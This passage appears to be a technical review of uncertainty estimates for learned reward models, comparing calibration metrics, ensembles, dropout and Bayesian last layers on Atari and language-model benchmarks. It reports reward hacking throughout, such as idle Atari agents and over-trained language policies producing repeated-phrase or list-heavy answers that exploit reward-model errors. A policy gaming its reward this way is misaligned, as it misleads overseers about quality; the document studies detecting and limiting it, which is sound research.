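*RewardUQ* gives each response a reward interval, centred on the predicted reward. It calls a comparison confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that are confident and correctly ranked, and the confident-false rate is the share that are confident and wrongly ranked. If these rates are $CT$ and $CF$ and the model's accuracy is $a$, the ranking score is

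$$\frac{CT}{a + \alpha(1-a)} - \frac{CF}{(1-a) + \alpha a}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score compares how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $CT - CF$, which gives more weight to accuracy. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$.

The bound calibration error tests the win probabilities that these intervals imply. The highest plausible probability that A beats B is calculated from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's. The test sorts these upper bounds into bins and, in each bin, records how far the actual share of wins exceeds the average bound, or zero if it doesn't. Using lower bounds gives the same result if each pair is counted twice, as A against B and as B against A.

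The table applies these measures to the 20 comparisons above. A prediction of 0.9 means a reward gap of 2.2, and a prediction of 0.6 means a gap of 0.4.

| Each reward, plus or minus | Range for a prediction of 0.6 | Confident-true | Confident-false | Ranking score | Bound calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 to 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 to 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
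| 5 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervals in the last row are so wide that they give almost no information. Their bound calibration error is still zero, because this measure penalises only bounds that the data violate, and every share of wins lies within the intervals. The confident-true rate reveals this problem, because a model with such wide intervals never makes a confident prediction.

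The ranking score has a weakness at the other extreme, where a model can get a high score from accuracy alone. The first row has no uncertainty, yet it scores higher than the second. With $\alpha = 0$ the order reverses, and the first row scores 0 while the second scores 0.13. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a model with 90% accuracy and no uncertainty would score 0.62.

*RewardUQ* first discards settings with an expected calibration error above 0.05 or a bound calibration error above 0.01, then chooses the remaining setting with the highest ranking score. Interval width also depends on a multiplier applied to the standard deviation, which is 2 for ensembles of small heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer. The comparison therefore tests each method together with its multiplier.

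*RewardUQ*'s separate intervals also ignore the correlation between the two rewards, as in the last-layer example. A posterior can therefore get a low confident-true rate because of uncertainty that cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

### Telling ignorance from disagreement

Well-calibrated predictions of choices don't show that a reward model's epistemic uncertainty is accurate. For example, a model might predict a 0.6 probability that A is preferred for every pair in two sets of comparisons. In the first set, 60% of annotators prefer A in each pair. In the second, all annotators agree on each pair, preferring A in 60% of pairs and B in the rest, but the model can't distinguish the two kinds of pair. A wins 60% of the time in both sets, so the model has the same ECE (0), Brier score (0.24) and log loss (0.67) on each.

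A second annotator's answer separates the two cases. If the first annotator prefers A, the second does so with probability 0.6 in the first set and 1 in the second. Johnson and colleagues turn this into an estimate of epistemic variance:

$$P(\text{first prefers A}) \times \big[P(\text{second prefers A} \mid \text{first prefers A}) - P(\text{A})\big].$$

This gives $0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.6) = 0$ for the first set and $0.6 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.24$ for the second.

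Johnson and colleagues train models to predict pairs of answers, letting them see one answer while predicting the other. If a model already predicts the true probability, seeing one answer doesn't improve its prediction of the other. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the estimated variance correctly measures how far the true probabilities spread around its prediction. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that under a stronger form of calibration, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average.

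The same idea can test an existing posterior. Suppose that among comparisons where the predicted probability of preferring A is near 0.6, the first of two annotators prefers A 60% of the time and both prefer A 45% of the time. The variance of the true probabilities is $0.45 - 0.6^2 = 0.09$, which one can compare with the posterior's average epistemic variance for those comparisons. The two annotators must answer independently, so asking one person twice doesn't work if they remember their first answer.

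A mismatch can occur even when the posterior was computed well. In one example from Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble and a Gaussian process trained on plenty of data made wrong predictions with high confidence, because neither could fit the true pattern. Paired answers reveal this kind of error, but more data of the same sort wouldn't remove it.

Scoring joint predictions is a more general test. In the second set above, the correct joint prediction for two answers has a log loss of 0.67. A model that treats the answers as independent gets 1.35, although its predictions for single answers are just as good. Unrelated questions don't reveal this difference, and most randomly chosen questions about text are unrelated. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore draws two inputs at random and tests joint predictions of several answers to them. Dwaracherla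 and colleagues, whose ensemble did well on this test, also used it to choose the learning rate.

### What a test out of distribution needs

A test on unfamiliar data should measure error and uncertainty at several degrees of shift from the training data. Gleave and Irving used one unfamiliar test set, 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles. A single set can show whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data, but not whether it continues to rise with the error as the shift grows. The following invented example compares two reward models that make the same errors.

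| Shift | Typical error in the reward gap | Standard deviation, model X | Standard deviation, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Large | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.00 |

X looks better on familiar data, but under a large shift its errors are nearly three times its standard deviation. Y is overconfident by a factor of two everywhere, so doubling its standard deviations corrects it. The correlation between error and standard deviation is 0.98 for X and 1 for Y, so it hardly distinguishes them.

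A natural way to measure distribution shift for a reward model is by how hard a policy has optimised against it, such as n in best-of-n sampling or the number of training steps. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses questions with known answers to compare the reward with the true accuracy of all 25,600 responses generated during a training run. Across 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy.

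The direction of the errors matters too, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. An average of squared errors does not show whether the errors are too high or too low. Park and colleagues found that their reward models tended to overestimate the chance of success, especially on unfamiliar competition problems and for weaker language models.

Tests also need enough data at each degree of distribution shift. In *CALIBER* (2026), which tests language models' confidence in their own answers, every method's accuracy was only about 5% on the most unfamiliar test set, so the calibration figures there depend on few correct answers.

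The annotators should stay the same while the texts change. If new annotators prefer shorter answers, the reward model's error rises even on familiar text, and a posterior fitted to the old preferences would not be expected to widen. Annotators may also disagree more about unfamiliar text, which raises the Brier score even if the predicted probabilities are no further from the true ones. This noise can be estimated and subtracted by collecting second answers to the same comparisons at each degree of shift. A gold model also needs to be checked, because text that is unfamiliar to the reward model may be unfamiliar to the gold model too. New human answers to a sample of comparisons at each degree of shift would show where the gold model becomes unreliable.

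## Which methods notice when a game-playing policy leaves the training data?

In some Atari games, an agent that never presses a button can survive for a very long time without scoring. A learned reward that adds a small amount for every step of survival rates such an agent highly. Brown and colleagues used this idle policy to test whether uncertainty can expose behaviour that exploits errors in a learned reward. They compared it with four checkpoints of an agent trained on the true score, labelled A to D in order of increasing skill. A method passes the test in a game if the idle policy's 5% lower bound is below those of all four checkpoints.

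The idle policy scores 0 in all five games, but its games differ in length. In Beam Rider and Seaquest it survives until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps, while D's games last 2,965 and 2,265 steps respectively. In Enduro its car crawls along the track for 3,322 steps, as long as A's game. In Space Invaders the aliens kill it after 504 steps, slightly sooner than they kill A.

### The sampled last layer

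The table gives the 5% lower bounds from Bayesian REX.

| Game | A | B | C | D | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 48.2 | 52.0 | 135.8 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 10.8 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 | 48.7 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

Bayesian REX succeeds most clearly in Beam Rider. The idle policy's mean return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for D, so ranking by the mean alone would have put it first among the five policies. Its bound, however, was far below A's. Bayesian REX also succeeds in Enduro and Space Invaders, but the idle policy already had the lowest mean in those games, so the uncertainty made no difference.

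In Breakout the idle policy's bound was above A's but below those of B, C and D. That run lasted only 7,000 steps, while the Breakout results for the other two methods use 99,994. The idle policy never releases the ball, so the screen hardly changes and the return should grow in proportion to the number of steps. Over 99,994 steps the bound would be about 14, higher than D's. Brown and Niekum ran the idle policy for 99,994 steps in their 2019 version, which used different features. Its mean return was 6,256.2 and its bound was −134.9, well below A's −1.7, so the result in Breakout depends on the features.

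The bound clearly fails in Seaquest, where it is 33 times as high for the idle policy as for D. The idle policy's mean return there was 2,471.6. If the returns are roughly Gaussian, their standard deviation was about 1,000, so nearly all the sampled reward functions gave idling a high return. The standard deviation was about the same in Beam Rider, so the posterior wasn't unusually narrow in Seaquest.

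Brown and colleagues repaired this by adding one ranked demonstration, a 3,000-step segment of idle play, and rerunning the Markov chain. The idle policy's bound fell to −578.2, while those of A to D were between −0.5 and 2.1. The repair takes little work, but someone must already have found the exploit. It also doesn't show whether the new posterior would detect a different exploit.

### A good policy with a very low bound

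In Breakout, the policy with the lowest bound was a good one. It was trained on the MAP reward and scored 401 points on average, with a mean predicted return of 98.2 but a bound of −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest that this policy was unfamiliar too. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no demonstration showed the ball hitting the top layers of bricks, and the rankings were also consistent with a goal of hitting only the lower bricks. Rejecting every policy with a bound below A's would have discarded this policy and kept the idle one.

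They then added one game from each policy to the rankings, placing the good policy's game best and the idle policy's game worst. The good policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. The idle policy's mean return became negative, at −5.0. The prior described earlier forbids a negative return for the lowest-ranked demonstration, so the second run can't have applied it to the new idle game. If the researchers dropped that prior, doing so may explain part of the improvement.

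### The ensemble

For comparison, Brown and colleagues trained five T-REX networks with different seeds and different random snippets of the same demonstrations. They ran 100 games of each policy through every network. They then subtracted each network's average predicted return for A from all of that network's predictions, which makes A's mean zero.

| Game | A | B | C | D | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
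| Beam Rider | −119.5 | −63.7 | −173.8 | −304.0 | −5,643.7 |
| Breakout | −506.3 | −1,509.1 | −1,780.7 | −2,140.0 | −95,987.2 |
| Enduro | −137.7 | −157.4 | 232.2 | 270.3 | −3,875.9 |
| Seaquest | −320.9 | −889.3 | −784.3 | −837.3 | −28,209.7 |
| Space Invaders | −136.8 | −47.9 | −6.0 | 9.0 | −311.9 |

The ensemble passes the test in all five games, but the idle policy also had the lowest mean return in each, from −211.9 in Space Invaders to −39,338.4 in Breakout. The test therefore doesn't show that disagreement between the networks adds information beyond their average.

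The ensemble's bounds rank the checkpoints poorly. Each game has four checkpoints, which make six pairs, and the bounds order only 14 of the 30 pairs across all games correctly. In Breakout, they rank all four checkpoints in reverse. The ensemble's means order 22 pairs correctly, and the last-layer bounds order 29.

The ensemble also gives low bounds to good but unfamiliar policies. In Space Invaders, the two policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards scored 1,144 and 928, well above D's 592. The ensemble gave them bounds of −392.4 and −387.2, both lower than the idle policy's.

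In Seaquest the ensemble may simply penalise long games. Compared with A, the idle policy loses an average of 0.20 per additional step, while B, C and D lose between 0.29 and 0.37. An agent trained on the ensemble's reward scored 0 in Seaquest, perhaps because it learned to end the game quickly, but the researchers don't report what it did.

### Dropout

The dropout network learned from full demonstrations, without self-supervised tasks. Brown and colleagues applied dropout to its last layer at a rate of 0.5, using the same mask for every frame of both demonstrations in a pair. At test time, they scored 100 games of each policy under 50 masks.

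| Game | A | B | C | D | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1.5 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 11.0 | −3,385.7 |
| Breakout | 5.2 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 28.5 | 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | 398.0 | 401.0 | 409.3 | 422.3 | 849.8 |
| Seaquest | 49.5 | 194.8 | 213.2 | 214.2 | 10,478.5 |
| Space Invaders | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 15.6 | −8.6 |

Dropout orders all 30 pairs of checkpoints correctly but fails to detect the idle policy in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. Enduro is the most informative failure, because the idle policy's game is no longer than A's, yet its bound is twice D's. Dropout does detect the idle policy in Beam Rider, but only from the spread, since the policy's mean return of 171.2 is well above D's 63.5.

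Brown and colleagues cite the objection that dropout's variance needn't shrink as data accumulate. That can't explain these failures by itself, since too much spread would lower the idle policy's bound. The failures come from a high mean with too little spread around it. In Breakout, the idle policy's bound is 35% below its mean, compared with 49% for D, although D's figure also includes variation between games.

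Agents trained on the dropout reward scored highest in Beam Rider, with 7,243 points against 5,925 for the ensemble and 5,870 for the better Bayesian REX policy. In Breakout they scored only 53, compared with 254 for the ensemble and 393 for the better Bayesian REX policy, and in Seaquest they scored 0.

### How much does game length explain?

A return is a sum over steps, so both its mean and its spread grow with the length of the game. Suppose every step of idling earns the same reward under any one reward function, and this reward has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across the posterior. If it is roughly Gaussian, the 5% lower bound after $T$ steps is

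$$T\,(m - 1.64\,s).$$

The idle policy's bounds are so extreme in both directions because length magnifies the bound without changing its sign. If $m$ is larger than $1.64\,s$, the bound rises the longer the policy survives, and after 99,994 steps it is higher than the bound for any normal game. If $m$ is smaller, the bound becomes extremely negative.

Dividing each bound by the average game length removes this effect. The ensemble's figures can't be converted this way because A's return has already been subtracted from them. The bounds per 1,000 steps for the other two methods are as follows.

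| Game | Last layer, A to D | Last layer, idle | Dropout, A to D | Dropout, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5.8 to 10.6 | −15.6 | −1.1 to 3.7 | −33.9 |
| Breakout | 2.5 to 6.8 | 0.1 | 25.7 to 29.1 | 39.1 |
| Enduro | 14.5 to 49.6 | −9.5 | 108.6 to 120.8 | 255.8 |
| Seaquest | 10.0 to 11.3 | 8.4 | 45.9 to 94.8 | 104.8 |
| Space Invaders | 37.4 to 75.2 | 7.5 | 1.5 to 18.4 | −17.1 |

When reward is measured per step, the last layer passes in all five games, while dropout still fails in the same three. Length therefore explains the last layer's failures but not dropout's. It also explains much of the posterior's apparent success, because in every game except Seaquest the last layer's mean reward per step alone ranks the idle policy last. In Seaquest, the idle policy's mean per step is about the same as D's, and its bound is lower only because its spread is wider.

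Ranking the checkpoints correctly is also weak evidence, because better agents survive longer. Counting steps alone would put 28 of the 30 pairs in the right order.

Brown and colleagues tested some games of equal length, but only for the last layer. In Beam Rider, they cut games from three policies to 2,000 steps. One policy, which exploited an earlier learned reward by darting left and right between two lines of enemy fire, scored 2 points and got the lowest bound, 10.2. A policy trained on the true score got 2,135 points but a bound of only 19.5, while one trained on the Bayesian REX reward scored 649 and had a bound of 38.1.

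The last layer did better on human play. One of the researchers played 1,000 steps of Beam Rider in four ways, including one where he moved and fired constantly but tried not to hit anything. The scores were 1,092, 396, 176 and 0, and the bounds fell in the same order, from 5.8 to 4.5, 2.4 and 0.8.

### What a fair rerun would change

The three methods differ in much more than how they represent uncertainty. Only the last-layer method used self-supervised features. The ensemble learned its rewards entirely from snippets, while Bayesian REX used snippets only to train its features and sampled the final weights using whole demonstrations. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) describes the code of a related method, D-REX, which pairs snippets of the same length. If the ensemble's pairs do too, adding a constant to the reward at every step would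 not change the comparisons, so they cannot determine that constant. A constant of −0.01 would lower the idle policy's return by about 1,000 over a full-length game, as much as its mean in Beam Rider. Subtracting A's return removes the constant only for the 1,373 steps that A's game lasts.

The bounds also measure different things. The last layer's bound reflects only uncertainty about the reward. The ensemble and dropout bounds include luck within the game as well, because the researchers pooled the individual games. The ensemble's bound is roughly the 25th-lowest of 500 returns, and all 25 could come from a single network that predicts low rewards.

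A fair rerun would give all three methods the same frozen features and comparisons, and would average over games before computing any bound. It would use at least 20 ensemble members, because five are too few to define a 5th percentile. It would score each policy over both full games and equal numbers of steps, always relative to the same reference policy. The test set should include both good and bad unfamiliar policies, so that a method can't pass by rejecting everything new.

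It would also need more games and repeated training runs. The ensemble passed in three games where dropout failed, and dropout never passed where the ensemble failed. If the two methods were equally good and the games independent, a 3–0 split in either direction would occur a quarter of the time.

### Later work in robotics

Zhou and Biyik compared a sampled last layer, a five-network ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and their subspace filter, but on familiar behaviour, since the test comparisons came from the same recordings as the training comparisons. On recordings of real robot arms, where each comparison paired a success with a failure, the sampled last layer and the filter predicted best. The researchers also trained policies on the learned rewards in 12 simulated tasks, and all five methods led to similar performance. These policies learned only from recorded data, with an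 algorithm designed to keep them close to it, so they had little opportunity to discover exploits such as idling. Zhou and Biyik leave the use of posteriors against such exploits to future work.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) rewarded disagreement within an ensemble, whereas a lower bound penalises it. A simulated drone learned to fly continuous loops with a random bonus added to its reward. The bonus grew with the disagreement between five networks, which encouraged the drone to try unfamiliar manoeuvres. The risk of doing this was limited because annotators kept comparing new clips during training and could correct the reward, much as the added demonstration did in Seaquest. With 1,000 simulated comparisons, the policy reached 88% of the performance of one trained on a hand-written reward, compared with 55% for ordinary preference learning.

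That result doesn't show whether the disagreement identified bad flying. Merk and colleagues included a loss term that pulls the average standard deviation towards 0.05, so they partly chose the size of the disagreement in advance. They also treated errors at different steps as independent when computing a whole clip's uncertainty. A 1.25-second clip has about 60 steps at the drone's 50 commands per second. If a network's errors persist from step to step, the clip's standard deviation could be up to eight times too small.

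## How well does the uncertainty hold up on unfamiliar text?

Language models can exploit errors in a learned reward, just as the idle policies did in Atari games. Yang and colleagues' 2024 work on reward models includes an extreme example. They asked a policy that had trained for too long against a small reward model for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It answered with a long string of repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a much larger gold model scored it −0.9. A useful posterior would assign high uncertainty to such text. Few studies measure this directly. Most either test the reward model on another dataset or check whether penalising uncertainty improves responses.

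### Four methods on RewardBench

*RewardUQ* is the broadest direct comparison. It trains reward models on three preference sets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the set used for the language model Tulu 3 (273,000). It tests them on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The base models are Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

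| Method | Source of the spread | Interval multiplier | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 multilayer heads | 2 | 32 billion |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 LoRA adapters | Not stated | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 masks | 2 | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Gaussian over the final weights | 0.5 | 32 billion |

If the reward is Gaussian, its true value falls within two standard deviations of the mean 95% of the time, and within half a standard deviation only 38% of the time.

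The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads when both learned from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Some runs began with Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. These runs did better than those that began with the general-purpose Qwen 3 models, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. When runs began with the general-purpose models, the adapters and dropout did better than the frozen methods because they can change the features.

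These results are stronger evidence about accuracy than about uncertainty. More accurate models get higher ranking scores, and starting from Skywork raised accuracy as well as the share of confident, correct predictions. The posterior also accounts only for the comparisons used to fit the final weights, at most 273,000, and not for the 26 million used to train the embedding.

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration probably worsened somewhat on the new data. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound calibration error below 0.04, while the settings had to meet limits of 0.05 and 0.01 on UltraFeedback. The clearest failure was a sharp rise in the bound calibration error for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

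The search over training settings may have affected the ensemble of heads too. For three of the ten base models, the selected settings left out the loss term that centres the rewards, so differences between the heads' arbitrary constants may have widened the intervals.

### Why a new dataset is a mild test

RewardBench differs from the training sets in its prompts, its responses and how its preferences were decided. But nobody chose its responses for scoring highly on the reward models being tested. Training against a reward model pushes a policy toward high-scoring responses, so the policy can produce text that no ordinary dataset contains.

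Eisenstein and colleagues measured how far reinforcement learning can move a model's answers from the preference data. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. A reward model could be well calibrated on RewardBench and still give confident but wrong scores to answers like these.

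*RewardUQ* reports its final results only on RewardBench, so they don't show whether the intervals widened when the text changed. The results also mix the effects of new text and new preferences, and a posterior wouldn't be expected to respond to new preferences.

### Penalising uncertainty in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling comes closer to the real problem because, as n grows, the selected responses have more unusually high scores from the reward model. Yang and colleagues used it to test Laplace-LoRA, with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

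They didn't need new responses for each value of n. If the $N$ stored responses to a prompt are sorted from the lowest to the highest learned score, response $i$ is the best of a random selection of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With four responses and $n = 2$, for example, there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked response is the best in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so their probabilities of being selected are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected quality of best-of-n sampling. At $n = 12{,}500$, all the weight is on one response per prompt, so the end of the curve depends on only 1,000 responses.

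If $\mu$ is the ordinary score and $\sigma$ its posterior standard deviation, Yang and colleagues ranked responses by either $\mu - k\sigma$ or $\mu - k\sigma^2$, for several values of $k$. They found the following:

- With a single reward model and no penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew.
- Either penalty improved the gold score considerably. The penalties also grew with n, as they should if the selected responses were becoming less familiar.
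- An ensemble without Laplace-LoRA did much better than a single model without it.
- Applying Laplace-LoRA to every member of the ensemble improved the results further.

The two penalties performed similarly, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. This may be because all responses to a prompt share an undetermined constant in their rewards. In the earlier last-layer example, the constant added 9 to both variances, making them 9.2 and 9, so the variances differ by 0.2 but the standard deviations by only 0.03. When the constant accounts for most of the variance, a penalty on the standard deviation acts much like a weaker penalty on the variance, and a larger $k$ makes up the difference.

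The combined method averages the members' scores and treats their errors as independent, so the variance of the average is the sum of the members' variances divided by the square of the number of members. This formula ignores how much the members disagree. Suppose five members give scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with a Laplace variance of 1. The formula gives a variance of 0.2. If each member were instead treated as one plausible account of the reward, the variance would be 3, which is the average variance within members (1) plus the variance between their scores (2). The extra improvement is encouraging, but the penalty could be too small for responses on which the members disagree strongly.

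Since the researchers tried several values of $k$, success doesn't show that $\sigma$ is the right size. A standard deviation ten times too small would work just as well with a $k$ ten times larger. The test shows that the uncertainty was higher for many of the responses the reward model overrated, which is useful but weaker than calibration. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

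### How much ensembles help

Yang and colleagues based their design on *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Some runs used the gold model's labels unchanged. In others, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

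In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the reward scale's zero is set, so the shape of the gold-score curves is more informative. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when samples were selected by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were selected by its minimum or with a variance penalty.

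In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL penalty of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that quality suffered. The advantage over a single reward model remained when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

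Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They compared ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately with ensembles whose members shared pre-training and differed only in fine-tuning. For reward models with 3 billion parameters, they measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original policy. The rate was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pre-training and 90% for one with separate pre-training.

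How the scores were combined made little difference there. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum did worse than the alternatives. The mean improves the score by averaging out some of the members' errors, without using uncertainty. Coste and colleagues may have found more benefit in caution because they used smaller reward models and searched much harder, with n up to 12,500 instead of 64. Cautious rules also did slightly better for the smaller models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested on summaries.

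Over-optimisation returned under reinforcement learning, which moved the policies much further. It was most common with single reward models, but it also occurred with many of the ensembles that shared pre-training. When ensemble members were pre-trained separately, the score given by the larger model fell only for ensembles of the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. But the larger model had learned from the same preference data, so it could make the same errors. Ratings from a different language model showed quality falling in more cases.

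*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning whole models separately may add little. It compared three full reward models to one model with three linear heads, and reinforcement learning reached similar gold scores with both. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found limited benefit from last-layer ensembles in best-of-n sampling, so the 2024 result may depend on the setting.

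### When every member makes the same mistake

Suppose an ordinary answer should get a reward of 1, and every ensemble member scores it correctly. An off-topic list should get 0, but members that have learned to favour lists score it 2. The table shows the list's combined score for an ensemble of five.

| Members that overrate the list | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
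| 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the five ensemble members' scores ranks the list above the ordinary answer once three members overrate it. With the variance penalty, this takes four. Taking the minimum score keeps the list below the ordinary answer as long as one member scores it correctly. If all five overrate the list, their disagreement is zero and every rule ranks it higher.

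Adding members to an ensemble doesn't reduce an error they all share. Write member $m$'s score as $r^* + b + e_m$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ the shared error and $e_m$ the member's own error. If the $e_m$ are independent with mean zero, their average goes to zero as the ensemble grows, but $b$ remains. The variance between members depends only on the $e_m$, so it contains no information about $b$.

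Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for the trained policy. With unbiased errors, a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward. With shared errors, the over-optimisation persists. Their analysis starts from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

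where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The damage can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. If 1% of the original policy's answers are off-topic lists and all five members overrate them, the share after training is 2.7% at $\beta = 1$, 60% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of failure. The share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half under three individual members and under the whole ensemble, even though its members were pre-trained separately. When they trained a model to write summaries that were factually consistent with an article, every member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A short, vague summary contains less that can be wrong, so different reward models can easily end up rewarding the same shortcut. Separate pre-training barely helped in this task.

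Pre-training ensemble members separately reduces the number of errors they all share. When one reward model chose the best of n summaries, models with the same pre-training seed scored its choices higher than models with a different seed did. The gap didn't disappear in larger models. Gleave and Irving had already suspected that shared pre-training explained why their ensemble's variance predicted its errors so poorly.

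Coste and colleagues' tests were less likely to reveal shared errors because they reversed labels at random, which makes the data noisier but doesn't favour lists or long answers. Human annotators can share a bias towards such answers, and every ensemble member trained on their labels will learn it.

### Does a posterior around one model escape this?

A Laplace approximation computes which changes to the weights the comparisons don't rule out, so it can report uncertainty even where separately trained networks would agree. In the earlier two-feature example, linear heads that differed only in their seeds agreed completely about the untested feature, while the posterior remained uncertain about it. If lists had a feature of their own that the comparisons never tested, a posterior could therefore flag lists that this ensemble would miss.

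A posterior still can't correct a bias that the annotators share, and it can also be wrong when it extrapolates. Suppose all the training responses are of similar length, and the comparisons imply that each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear reward model then predicts that 1,000 extra words add 5, with a standard deviation of 1, so the 5% lower bound is 3.4. For 2,000 extra words, the mean and standard deviation both double, and the bound rises to 6.7. Even a cautious policy that maximizes this bound would therefore keep making its answers longer. People may well prefer a slightly longer answer without wanting one that is thousands of words longer, but no reward function in this posterior can represent that preference, because they are all linear in length.

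The frozen pre-trained weights are another source of shared error. Every sample from a Laplace-LoRA posterior uses them, just as every member of an ensemble with shared pre-training starts from the same weights. If pre-training has made the network treat two kinds of text alike, a form of feature collapse, small changes to the adapters may not separate them. An ensemble with separate pre-training can reveal some of this uncertainty because its members start from different features. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in dropout and epistemic neural networks, since neither measures how far a text is from the training data.

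A posterior can therefore detect some errors that an ensemble's members share, and an ensemble of separately pre-trained models can detect some that a posterior around one model misses. Combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble produced gains consistent with this, but the members of that ensemble shared their pre-training. No best-of-n result here compares a Laplace approximation with a separately pre-trained ensemble.

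### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty instead of tuning one. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior $p$ over a response's reward with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$. The cautious reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

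For a Gaussian posterior, the expectation on the right is $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, which gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The same formula covers the rules that Coste and colleagues used. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum over the ensemble. In the Gaussian case, the formula becomes their variance penalty with a fixed coefficient. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two could differ.

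This penalty comes from the adversary rather than from Bayes' rule. The policy's objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior only replaces the reward with its posterior mean $\mu$. Hahami and colleagues describe another way of averaging over the posterior, which adds $\sigma^2/2\beta$ and so favours uncertain responses.

For the length example above, with $\beta = 0.1$, the cautious reward for $d$ hundred extra words is $0.5d - 0.05d^2$. It peaks at 500 extra words, so a variance penalty can stop the growth that the 5% lower bound allowed. But if the posterior's standard deviation $\sigma$ were half as large, the penalty would be a quarter as large and the peak would move to 2,000 extra words. Where the data outweigh the prior, the last-layer shortcut of leaving out the factor $w$ makes $\sigma$ too small by at least a factor of two. When $\beta$ sets the penalty's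 coefficient, $k$ can't be tuned to compensate for this error.

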